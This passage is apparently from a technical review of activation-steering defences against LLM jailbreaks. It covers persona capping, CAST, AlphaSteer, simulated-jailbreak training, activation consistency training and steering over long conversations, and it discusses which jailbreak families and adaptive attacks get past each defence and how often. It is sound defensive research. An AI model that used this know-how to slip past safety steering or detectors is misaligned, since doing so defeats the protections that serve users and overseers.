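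Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's distance from the assistant persona predicts harmful answers. They gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question on the next turn. Models tended to give more harmful answers when their first reply was further from the assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first reply was close to the assistant persona, harmful answers very rarely followed.

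The correlations are moderate partly because the choice of character also matters. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so one axis can't capture everything a persona adds.

Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate of harmful answers to persona jailbreaks. The models usually engaged with the question rather than refusing, and redirected it towards something harmless, such as a boycott instead of property damage. The Assistant Axis therefore differs from a refusal direction, and counting only refusals would miss much of its benefit.

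### How a cap differs from an added vector

Adding a constant vector also moves activations that are already typical of the assistant, whereas a cap raises only those below its floor $\tau$. If $v$ has length one, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of activation $h$ along the axis. As a hypothetical example, suppose a default reply is at 12, a persona reply is at 4 and the floor is 10. The cap would raise only the persona reply, but the constant vector would move both.

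| Reply | Before | After adding 6 | After capping at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Persona | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The persona reply is 6 below the floor, so the cap adds $6v$. The default reply is already above the floor, so the cap leaves it unchanged. A cap is a steering vector whose strength depends on the activation, $\lambda = \max(\tau-\langle h,v\rangle,\,0)$. Lu and colleagues recalculate this strength at every token, so the cap can correct a reply that starts as the assistant and later slips into character.

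The cap needs no harmfulness detector, but it doesn't distinguish harmful personas from harmless ones, so it would also raise the activations of a model playing a friendly pirate. This should interfere less than a refusal vector would, because the cap moves the model towards its normal manner of answering, not towards refusal. In one example, capped Qwen still took on the role of an insider-trading broker but refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

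### What capping did in Qwen and Llama

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Capping a single layer was not enough for a useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, counting from the input.

These settings reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%. The study's three models started with jailbreak success rates of 65.3% to 88.5%, so a 60% relative reduction would leave rates of about 26% to 35%. Capping therefore removes much of the risk but is not a sufficient defence against persona jailbreaks.

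The models kept their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved individual scores. None of these tests measures whether a model can still play a harmless character well. A company that sells AI companions or story characters would need to test that before using a cap.

The comparison is also somewhat biased towards capping, because Lu and colleagues searched over layers and floors and reported the settings with the best balance of safety and capability. They checked those settings in several conversations outside the jailbreak set, where capping reduced the model's encouragement of delusions and social isolation. These case studies show that capping can help, but not how often it does.

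### An assistant direction built in English

Switching languages can change both the direction of the Assistant Axis and the position of a normal reply along it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the other languages' axes ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

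| Languages, by share of web pages | Mean cosine with the English axis |
|---|---|
| High (over 1%) | 0.846 |
| Medium (0.1–1%) | 0.777 |
| Low (under 0.1%) | 0.577 |

Sampling noise explains little of this. Two separate extractions had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Dividing the Swahili–English cosine by the square root of the product of these two values roughly corrects for noise and raises it only from 0.378 to 0.41. Machine translation could account for some of the remaining difference, because no native speakers checked the prompts. A large amount of text doesn't guarantee a close match, since the cosine for Chinese was 0.621.

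A cosine of 0.743 means that a step along the English axis moves the model 74% as far along the other language's own axis. The English axis lost much less of its effect on behaviour than this might suggest. In nine languages, the researchers combined the AIM persona template with harmful requests and steered Qwen along either the English axis or the language's own. Steering towards the assistant lowered the average rate of clearly harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9% at the largest strength. The language's own axis lowered it slightly more at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one, where it was 1.8 percentage points. When steering away from the assistant, the language's own axis increased harmful assistance by an average of 2.1 points more than the English axis did.

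A cap has a larger problem because it depends on an exact position. The average default reply lay above the English floor in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages. An English cap would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages even without a persona, with the largest changes in languages that have little web text. Recalibrating the floor for each language would address this, but it requires enough default and roleplay replies in that language.

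It is less clear how much of its effect a refusal vector loses between languages. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, while Oppong and colleagues found that an English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages. Stein and colleagues used directions built in English to increase refusal of harmful requests in several languages. An English refusal vector may therefore work well in another language even when an English persona cap does not, but a developer would have to measure its effect and the over-refusal it causes in that language.

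## Do steering defences trained on known jailbreaks stop new ones?

Steering defences trained on known jailbreaks only partly stop new ones. A fixed refusal vector often works on kinds of jailbreak that its builders never collected, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Selective defences refuse fewer harmless requests because they learn which inputs to steer, but this learned selection carries over to new jailbreaks much less well. In the most direct test, a selective defence removed about 90% of the harmfulness of attacks it had trained on, but slightly less than half the harmfulness of attacks it had not trained on.

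### How CAST decides when to steer

In conditional activation steering (CAST), Lee and colleagues add a refusal vector $v$ or leave it out, depending on how the input compares with a condition vector $c$. To compute $c$, they average the activations over all tokens of each harmful and harmless calibration prompt, subtract the overall mean, and take the direction along which the results vary most.

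During inference, CAST compares the activation $h$ with its projection onto $c$. The projection lies along $c$, so the cosine similarity between the two is the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. Apart from a nonlinear step that Lee and colleagues add in practice, the rule is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda v & \text{if } |\cos(h, c)| > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

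In some layers harmful prompts fall below the threshold $\theta$, so the inequality is reversed. A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the inequality. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) and *PatchBench* (2026), which both re-implement CAST for comparison, choose the settings with the highest F1 score, which drops when the detector misses harmful prompts or raises false alarms. The search measures only how well the detector separates the prompts used in it, so a good score does not show that the detector will recognise an unfamiliar template.

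Prompts that the detector misses get no steering, so a better vector can't help with them. Suppose a new template succeeds 80% of the time, steering lowers that to 5%, and the detector flags only 30% of the prompts. Attacks then succeed 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 80% = 57.5% of the time. Even a perfect refusal vector would only lower this to 56%, so increasing the steering strength would barely help. When the detector does flag a prompt, a fixed refusal may work as well as steering, as it did in Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison.

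The detector may miss more attacks if it averages over the whole prompt, because a 12-token request inside a 400-token template makes up only 3% of the tokens in the average, although attention may carry some information about the request into the others. Misses may also be more likely because, according to *C-ΔΘ*, Lee and colleagues' code checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, although their paper describes a method that can also react to generated text. Chua and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama were strong again during replies to two kinds of jailbreak, so a later check might catch some attacks that the first one misses.

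In *AlphaSteer*'s tests, CAST left the defence success rate against AIM, the amoral persona template, unchanged at 92% in Llama-3.1-8B and 25% in Qwen2.5-7B. This would happen if the detector never fired. Yet CAST lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems to 0% in all three models tested. *AlphaSteer* attributes this to the detector misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts. That is plausible, because the harmless calibration prompts were everyday instructions, but an exact zero in every model could also mean there was an error in the set-up.

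### How AlphaSteer learns a correction

AlphaSteer has no switch. It learns a matrix $\Delta$ that turns each activation into its own correction:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The correction should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. The method achieves this in two steps.

AlphaSteer first collects activations from harmless prompts and looks for directions in which they have no component. These directions form the null space, and a matrix $P$ projects any activation onto it. With many prompts, harmless activations have some component in almost every direction, so AlphaSteer treats the directions with the smallest components as the null space. Harmless activations therefore stay nearly, rather than exactly, unchanged.

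Second, it fits a matrix $\tilde\Delta$ by regularised least squares so that $\tilde\Delta P h$ is close to $r$ for every malicious training prompt. The final matrix is $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$.

An invented three-dimensional example shows how a new jailbreak can get past the defence. Harmless activations vary only along the first coordinate, so $P$ keeps the other two. Every known jailbreak has a second coordinate of 2 and a third of 0. With very weak regularisation, the best fit adds $r$ times half the second coordinate.

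| Input | Activation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | (5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Known jailbreak | (4, 2, 0) | $r$ |
| New jailbreak | (4, 0.2, 2) | $0.1r$ |

The third coordinate easily distinguishes the new jailbreak from harmless requests. But no training prompt used that coordinate, so the fit gives it no weight and the correction is a tenth of the size needed.

AlphaSteer does well on ordinary measures. Its average defence success rate over seven attacks was above 90% in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. Adding the refusal vector to every input lowered that compliance from 92.4% to 4.0% in Llama. AlphaSteer did worst on cipher attacks in Llama, stopping only 63% of them. Adding the refusal vector to every input stopped them all, so AlphaSteer's learned matrix probably added too little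 of the vector to those prompts.

High averages like these, or AdaSteer's, say little about new jailbreaks unless the training data leave out the family being tested.

### Adding one attack family at a time

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Steering Beyond the Support*, using AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B. They trained AlphaSteer on GCG alone, then added AutoDAN, then GPTFuzz, which mutates handwritten templates. Finally, they added PAIR and TAP, which both rewrite the request repeatedly, and FewShot, which has a language model write attacks from a few examples.

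They scored answers with StrongReject, a small language model trained to judge how far an answer fulfils a harmful request. As Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) explain in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, the judge assigns probabilities $p_1$ to $p_5$ to five levels of compliance, and the score is their weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{i-1}{4}$$

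Chen and colleagues multiply the score by 100, and 0 is the safest. An average of 30 could mean that 30% of answers were fully harmful or that 60% were half as harmful, so the average isn't an attack success rate.

In the table, "new" marks families that were absent from AlphaSteer's training data.

| Attack | Undefended | Trained on GCG | + AutoDAN | + GPTFuzz | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
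| GCG | 63.34 | 8.78 | 8.12 | 8.43 | 8.22 |
| AutoDAN | 74.67 | 35.78 (new) | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.84 |
| GPTFuzz | 51.34 | 27.13 (new) | 24.39 (new) | 4.21 | 3.40 |
| PAIR | 62.86 | 38.47 (new) | 37.45 (new) | 35.66 (new) | 7.77 |
| TAP | 65.49 | 41.26 (new) | 38.38 (new) | 36.72 (new) | 7.20 |
| FewShot | 40.59 | 18.80 (new) | 16.67 (new) | 16.38 (new) | 6.75 |
| Average of new families | | 32.29 | 29.23 | 29.58 | |

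AlphaSteer helps against new families. The undefended model averages between 55 and 59 on the same sets of attacks, and the defence lowers that score by 45% to 47%, compared with 90% when all six families are in the training data.

More variety in training helped surprisingly little. The averages in the last row cover a different set of families each time, so the three families left out of training until the last step give a better comparison. Their average was 32.8 after training on GCG alone, 30.8 after adding AutoDAN and 29.6 after adding GPTFuzz, then 7.2 once they were in the training data. Little protection carried over even between AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which both produce readable templates. The experiment does not show whether training on PAIR would protect against TAP, its closest relative, because both were added in the last step.

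Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they tested one model and one order of families. Still, a poorly tuned baseline would not easily explain the large drop for each family once it is added to the training data. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also reran AlphaSteer against its own method, so its comparison isn't neutral either, and it tested toxicity rather than jailbreaks. It reports that AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off between steering and general knowledge in all three models, particularly in Qwen2.5 7B.

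### One jailbreak's vector against the others

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) built a separate "jailbreak vector" for each of about a dozen kinds of jailbreak. Each vector was the activation at the end of a jailbroken request minus the activation for the plain version, averaged over many requests. Subtracting the vector during inference should move a jailbreak's activation back towards that of the plain request, which the model would refuse.

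They tried each vector on 20 prompts from each kind of jailbreak, all of which had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without steering is 100%. The table gives the average rate with steering for some of the vectors. Each average includes the vector's own kind of jailbreak, which makes up only about one in thirteen of the prompts.

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
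|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | not built |
| AIM persona | 3.85% | 0.38% | 0.00% | 4.29% |
| Rules against long words and punctuation | 0.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.71% |
| "Evil confidant" persona | 0.00% | 1.15% | 0.42% | 10.71% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 1.92% | 13.85% | 0.00% | 2.14% |
| Wikipedia article with a title | 13.08% | 10.00% | 0.42% | 5.71% |
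| Random vector of the same length | 66.15% | 56.54% | 61.25% | 71.43% |

Ball and colleagues made a steering vector from meaningless GCG strings, and it stopped every persona, style and story jailbreak in the three models where they tried it. Random vectors had a much smaller effect, partly because they made the answers incoherent. The vectors from different jailbreaks pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding them to plain harmful requests produced jailbreaks, so they seem to capture something that makes the attacks work.

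The two experiments are compatible because only AlphaSteer depends on detecting new jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues subtract the same vector from every prompt, whereas AlphaSteer has to detect a jailbreak before it can add much of the refusal vector. The direction that stops jailbreaks therefore appears to be shared across many jailbreak families, while the features AlphaSteer uses to detect them appear to be more specific to each family.

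The result from Ball and colleagues is less useful for a defender than it looks. The transfer test contains only successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the vectors would make a model refuse. The models are also from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody adapted the attacks to the defence.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

If selection fails because the training data cover too few jailbreaks, a defender could try to generate the missing activations. Chen and colleagues generate them without writing any jailbreak prompts.

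They start with harmful requests that the model refuses and look for directions which, when added at an early layer, cause a large and consistent change at a later one. They search for 512 directions at once and penalise similar ones. Many of these directions jailbreak the model. For an average harmful request, 148 of the 512 produced a harmful answer in Llama-3-8B, 185 in Qwen2.5-7B and 267 in Mistral-7B. A simulated jailbreak is the refused request's activation plus one of these directions:

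$$h_{\text{sim}} = h_{\text{refused}} + Rv$$

They choose the size $R$ so that the push changes the model's behaviour without turning its output into nonsense.

The second part is a small neural network $f$, called a potential, which assigns a number to every activation. Training makes this number higher for refused requests than for harmless ones or simulated jailbreaks. The gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which the number rises fastest, and it differs from one activation to the next. The defence follows it for 20 small steps:

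$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta \nabla f\!\left(h^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Additional training terms make the potential steep around jailbroken activations and nearly flat around harmless ones, so the harmless ones hardly move.

Training then alternates between attack and repair. The attack step searches for simulated jailbreaks where the gradient is weak, since the defence would hardly move them. The repair step retrains the potential to be steeper there. Without this search, the simulated activations covered much less of the space that real jailbreaks occupy in Llama, and the defence was weaker. Chen and colleagues treat the overlap as a helpful indicator, not proof of the cause.

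The next table gives the scores without and with the defence. The last row is the share of borderline harmless questions from OR-Bench that the model refused.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29.79 to 4.31 | 63.34 to 7.10 | 49.94 to 4.82 |
| AutoDAN | 3.04 to 1.37 | 74.67 to 1.35 | 38.81 to 1.59 |
| GPTFuzz | 11.44 to 2.10 | 51.34 to 3.21 | 25.68 to 3.95 |
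| PAIR | 15.96 to 6.07 | 62.86 to 6.31 | 32.62 to 5.86 |
| TAP | 17.20 to 6.31 | 65.49 to 6.69 | 34.31 to 6.05 |
| FewShot | 12.16 to 3.90 | 40.59 to 6.92 | 18.27 to 4.50 |
| Average | 14.93 to 4.01 | 59.72 to 5.26 | 33.27 to 4.46 |
| Over-refusal | 7.4% to 16.6% | 1.7% to 20.7% | 4.6% to 23.3% |

The method was trained without any real jailbreaks, but on Mistral it did about as well as AlphaSteer, which averaged 5.86 after training on all six jailbreak families. On Qwen, AlphaSteer did slightly better against PAIR, TAP and FewShot. The abstract describes the scores as mostly below 5%, which is true of 10 of the 18.

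The increase in over-refusal is large, although AlphaSteer's was a little larger, at 24.4% to 25.6%. AlphaSteer's near-zero effect on harmless prompts therefore doesn't extend to borderline questions. Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to scramble its activations on harmful content, protected Mistral about as well but made it refuse 83.3% of these questions. The new method may look somewhat better here than it would on unfamiliar questions, because 500 of its training prompts also came from OR-Bench.

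The simulated data may matter more than the complicated potential. On PAIR in Mistral, a one-step, AlphaSteer-style linear correction scored 7.75 and the full method scored 6.31. If both used the same simulated training data, as the comparison implies, the simple correction gets most of the benefit.

The test is also not entirely held out, because Chen and colleagues chose 20 steps after comparing safety and over-refusal at several settings, and they measured safety on HarmBench, which also supplied the final test. None of the six attack families encodes the request, and they warn that it may be hard to reproduce the activations caused by ciphers or Base64 by adding directions to plain requests.

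### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker can create a new attack by aiming an existing method at the defended model. Chen and colleagues tried this with GCG on Mistral.

| Setting | StrongReject score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 63.34 |
| Defence, ordinary GCG | 7.10 |
| Defence, GCG optimised against the defended model | 12.55 |
| Defence, GCG that also uses the potential | 15.54 |

The most informed attacker looks for a string that makes a harmful answer likely and produces an activation where the gradient is weak. In Mistral the step size is 0.2, so 20 steps along a gradient of length 1 move an activation by up to 4 units, while a gradient of length 0.1 would move it only about 0.4.

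This attacker more than doubles the score but still reaches only a quarter of GCG's score on an undefended model. That is encouraging, and probably better than a simple detector would do, since an attacker who gets past a detector faces no further defence. But the result covers one attack on one model, and the attacker's search is close to the one the defence trained against. Someone who knows the defence could instead use PAIR or TAP, which score nearly as high as GCG against it without adaptation.

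### Changing the weights, then extracting a vector

Activation consistency training (ACT) changes the model's weights instead of its activations during use. Each training pair contains a plain harmful request and a jailbroken version. Training makes the activations at the fixed template tokens before the reply match those that the original model had for the plain request:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \left\lVert h_{\text{trained}}(p_{\text{jailbreak}})_{\ell,t} - h_{\text{original}}(p_{\text{plain}})_{\ell,t} \right\rVert^2$$

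The sum runs over all layers $\ell$ and about six shared tokens $t$. A similar term for harmless prompts holds their activations in place.

Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on about 100 such pairs each. The jailbreaks were PAIR-style rewrites. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker received the model's answers and their scores, and had 40 attempts at each harmful request.

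Shah and colleagues also extracted a steering vector from each trained model by taking its average activation on jailbreak prompts and subtracting the average from before training. If training has worked, the average after training is close to the activation for the plain request, so the vector should be roughly the reverse of a jailbreak vector from Ball and colleagues. Shah and colleagues added the vector to the original model and also measured how often it refused harmless requests, which gives some idea of a side effect that the earlier study did not cover.

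| Model | Fixed attacks, before and after ACT | Adaptive attacks, before and after ACT | Jailbreaks refused with the vector only | Harmless requests refused with the vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% to 0.0% | 100% to 0% | 100% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% to 2.4% | 100% to 14% | 99.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% to 1.0% | 97% to 0% | 72.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% to 11.2% | 88% to 33% | 33.7% | 5.1% |
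| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% to 4.5% | 94% to 1% | 53.2% | output unusable |

The second and third columns are attack success rates, and the last two count replies that open with a stock refusal. The vector reproduces only part of the trained defence. In the two Qwen models, it can stop nearly all the fixed jailbreaks, but it then refuses many harmless requests too. At half the strength, Qwen3-8B refused 61.2% of jailbreaks and no harmless requests. In the other three models, Shah and colleagues found no setting that worked cleanly, and some of Phi-4's replies were empty. They suspect that further tuning of layers and strengths would help.

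The gap likely exists because the trained weights can compute a different correction for each prompt, including almost none for a harmless one, while the vector adds the average correction for every prompt. ACT also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points.

The evidence that ACT works on new kinds of jailbreak is mixed. The fixed test attacks resemble the training pairs, and the adaptive attacker started from PAIR-style examples, so neither tests ACT on an unseen family. A better test replaced the model's chain of thought with one containing a decision to comply. ACT's training included nothing like this, yet all five models still refused at least 98% of the time. Shah and colleagues caution that an attacker with access to the model's gradients might still succeed.

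All of these results come from open-weight models with at most 20 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues report that Irpan and colleagues, who introduced ACT in 2025, also tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. Across that model and two generations of Gemma, Irpan and colleagues found ACT slightly less robust to jailbreaks than training on the model's outputs. Their experiment changed the models' weights, so it provides little evidence about how well a steering vector would protect a commercial model.

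## Does steering fade in long prompts and conversations?

Steering can fade over a long conversation, but the effect of adding a vector at every token can also build up until the text becomes incoherent. The source of the length matters, whether it is a long input before the request, many turns of conversation, or a long answer. The safety evidence is clearest for long answers. The main tests of conversations steered models towards topics such as islands, and the long-input test suppressed habits such as including a telephone number.

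### How edits build up in the attention cache

A model writes one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the software stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in each layer, in what is called the attention cache or KV cache. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Each layer computes keys and values from the token's activation, so steering a token also changes what later layers store for it. If steering continues at every token, the steering vector affects each new token both directly and through its attention to earlier steered tokens.

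An analysis of a single attention head by Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, helps estimate the second effect. If the edits leave the attention weights unchanged, adding $\lambda v$ to some of the tokens changes the head's output by

$$\Delta o = \lambda\, s\, W_V v$$

where $s$ is the share of attention that goes to the steered tokens and $W_V$ is the matrix that turns activations into values.

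Suppose attention is spread evenly and the experimenter steers only the reply. After a 100-token prompt, $s$ is 17% when the reply has 20 tokens and 75% when it has 300. After a 3,000-token document, $s$ is only 9% for a 300-token reply. Real attention is uneven, but the example shows why a long reply can strengthen this effect while a long input weakens it. The vector that the experimenter adds directly to each new token is the same in both cases.

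Since $s$ cannot exceed 100%, a vector added at one layer cannot build up without limit through the cache alone. But the generated text also stays in the conversation, and models tend to continue in the style of what came before. A reply that gets stuck repeating itself can make the next one do the same. Clearing the cache between turns and reprocessing the conversation without steering would remove the old edits but leave the old text.

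*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effect of ordinary steering can grow across layers and over time, which makes it unstable and sensitive to its settings. The paper proposes changing the stored keys and values of one token just once, after the model has processed the prompt. The method doesn't edit later tokens, but they still attend to the changed entry.

### Twenty turns with Qwen3-8B

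*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested several steering methods in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The five target concepts were textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative art criticism, mathematics and islands, none of which is a safety behaviour. Each method ran in 30 conversations, with replies of up to 300 tokens. The follow-up questions referred back to earlier replies, and the edited states stayed in the cache.

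A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table compares averages over the first three turns with averages over the last three.

| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% to 50% | 65% to 13% | 36% to 10% |
| RepE (direction from a matrix decomposition) | 30% to 34% | 39% to 6% | 15% to 2% |
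| PCA (main directions of variation) | 9% to 4% | 100% to 100% | 9% to 4% |
| Linear-AcT (learned shift and scaling) | 66% to 59% | 83% to 76% | 52% to 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% to 98% | 98% to 83% | 93% to 80% |
| System prompt | 91% to 71% | 100% to 100% | 91% to 71% |

With contrastive activation addition, the model expressed the concept as often at the end as at the start, but its replies fell into repetition loops. With the system prompt, it kept writing fluently but mentioned the concept less by the end. A developer who looked only at the last column, which declines for both methods, might respond by steering harder, which would probably make the loops worse.

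The same mistake is possible with a refusal vector. Incoherent text rarely counts as a harmful answer, so a defence that gradually makes the model's replies incoherent could still have a low attack success rate. Tests on long conversations therefore have to measure text quality as well as safety.

With contrastive activation addition, only 65% of replies were fluent even in the first three turns. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings based on the first reply, so a lower steering strength might have worked for longer. The test also can't separate the effects of the cached edits and the repetitive text, since both stayed in the conversation.

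Their own method, contrastive covariance steering, tries to remove unwanted content from the vector. It starts with the target concept's mean activation $\mu_t$ minus the average of all the concept means, $\mu_G$. It then looks for directions along which activations for the target concept vary a lot and those for the $N$ other concepts vary little:

$$A = S_t - \frac{r}{N}\sum_{c \neq t} S_c, \qquad v = WW^{\top}(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

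Each matrix $S$ describes how one concept's activations spread around $\mu_G$, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise directions that the other concepts use. The columns of $W$ are the leading eigenvectors of $A$, so $v$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them.

In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The projection reduced the vector's cosine similarity with the direction for that topic group from 0.849 to 0.071, and the drop in its steering score from 46% to 12%. A vector that carries an unwanted topic or style adds it at every token, which may explain why the cleaner vector stayed fluent for longer. It may also have needed less strength.

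At the end of the conversations, the new method led the system prompt by 9 percentage points, or about eight replies out of 90. With 30 conversations for each method, that lead could be due to chance. The collapse of contrastive activation addition is much larger, but it was measured on one model and five topics.

### DIAL weakens over ten turns

A method can also stay active at every token and still fade. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small network that takes a written instruction and a requested level of adherence, then edits the model's activations to match. For each token, the network predicts a direction $u$ and a floor $\tau$. The main part of the edit is

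$$h' = h + \max(\tau - \langle u,h\rangle,\,0)\,u$$

DIAL's edit has the same form as the persona cap of Lu and colleagues, but its direction and floor change from token to token. DIAL then adjusts the length of the resulting vector. Because the edit adds only enough to reach the floor, its effect should be less likely to build up than that of a constant vector.

The conversation test combined ten separate requests into one ten-turn conversation for each of 100 concepts absent from training. The model appears to have been Gemma-2-9B, based on the training times. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 2, and the overall score combined concept expression, relevance to the request and fluency.

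DIAL's concept score fell from 1.55 in the first turn to 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. The conversation itself caused much of this drop, since DIAL scored 0.65 lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked separately. The score for an instruction given only in the first message fell faster, from 1.44 to 0.64 and then 0.20, close to the 0.16 of a model with no steering.

| Method | Concept score at turn 10 | Overall score at turn 10 |
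|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DIAL | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Instruction repeated in every message | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Repeated instruction and DIAL | 1.62 | 1.47 |

Training with longer contexts largely fixed the fading. When half of the training requests followed one to four unrelated turns, DIAL's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns. This training took 12.0 GPU-hours instead of 4.06. Repeating the instruction in every message worked about as well by the tenth turn and needed no steering, so it is worth trying first.

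DIAL's loss of concept expression differs from the result for contrastive activation addition on Qwen3-8B, but the two tests used different methods and different kinds of conversation. In the 20-turn Qwen3-8B test, follow-up questions referred back to replies that often contained the concept, which may have helped it persist. DIAL's requests were unrelated to one another. This may also be why its first-message instruction nearly stopped working within ten turns, while the system prompt in the Qwen3-8B test still worked in 71% of replies after 20 turns.

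Refusal vectors usually come from contrastive prompts that are single short messages. DIAL's gain from longer training contexts suggests that adding earlier turns to these prompts might help, but a difference in means is much simpler than DIAL's trained network and may not benefit as much. DIAL was not tested on harmful-request benchmarks. Lu and colleagues' case studies of capping are closer to safety, but they concern a persona direction rather than a refusal vector.

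### Fifty paragraphs of reasoning

Steering need not fade or build up over a long answer if the edits are far apart. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B while it reasoned about maths problems, using a direction that makes the model less likely to stop and doubt its work. He added the vector only at paragraph breaks, but at a high strength, with a norm equal to the activation's.

In one test, steering at every paragraph break removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt throughout the first 50 paragraphs. The detector only looked for English phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me verify", so it could miss doubt expressed in other words or languages. The steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems.

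Vitenko also separated the effect of the cached edits from that of the text. He ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the edits, and compared the probabilities of the later tokens. For 99.1% of these tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%. With the text fixed, the cached edits therefore had little influence on the next token, although small changes at many tokens could still add up.

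This doesn't show that editing every token is safe. Steering once per paragraph leaves most of the cached states unedited, so $s$ is probably small. Vitenko warns, citing Kang and colleagues, that edits at every token can make output incoherent. Even occasional edits can cause trouble if they are strong enough. When the added vector was twice as long as the activation, 39% of Qwen3-235B's answers ran to the token limit, which Vitenko attributes to loops.

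In Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal-steering experiments on Falcon-Mamba, more of the roleplay attacks succeeded when replies were longer, and most of the text in those longer replies was incoherent. Falcon-Mamba has no attention cache, so steered text can deteriorate without one.

### One edited token can start a refusal

If steering every token damages a long answer, a developer could steer only the beginning. Zhu and Zhu call this prefix steering. They add an existing vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continue for a few generated tokens, and then stop. In one example, they gave OLMo 3 7B a request for drug-synthesis instructions and steered only the last prompt token. This led the model to begin its reply with "Sorry", and it completed the refusal without further steering.

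The experiments measured safety on HarmBench and general ability on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions. In OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix of the answer kept most of the safety effect of steering the whole answer and preserved more ability. Steering for longer added a little safety but reduced ability further. Tests on three other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, often showed the same trade-off, although steering the whole answer sometimes gave stronger control.

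Part of the advantage could come from the choice of strengths. Zhu and Zhu tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for simple addition. Full steering applies the same strength at many more tokens, so it might have done better at a strength between two of those tested.

A stronger edit at one token can partly replace weaker edits at many. If the attention weights stay the same, the strength needed at token $j$ to match an edit of strength $\lambda$ at all the tokens in a set $S$ is

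$$\beta^{*} = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention on token $i$, and $j$ belongs to $S$. For example, suppose that the steered tokens receive 60% of the attention in total and the last prompt token receives 5%. Matching a strength of 0.1 at all of them would then take $0.1 \times 0.60 / 0.05 = 1.2$ at the last prompt token alone. In a test on HarmBench prompts, this formula gave the closest match to steering 128 tokens among the strengths tried. The match was in the output of the attention heads, so it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

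As an answer grows, each new token takes some attention away from the edited token. That should weaken the edit's influence through the cache, but the word "Sorry" and the rest of the refusal remain in the text. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the altered internal state or the generated text sustains the behaviour.

The effect of steering can last beyond the first few words. Zhu and Zhu also steered the format of final answers to maths problems. Brief edits at the start still influenced the format, even though the answers appeared only after a stretch of reasoning.

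A persona may be harder to overcome this way. In Bosco and Srinivasan's roleplay test, the model began some replies with a refusal and then returned to character, even though steering continued throughout. A defender who uses a short prefix would therefore need to check whole answers, not only the first sentence.

### Many-shot prompts and long documents

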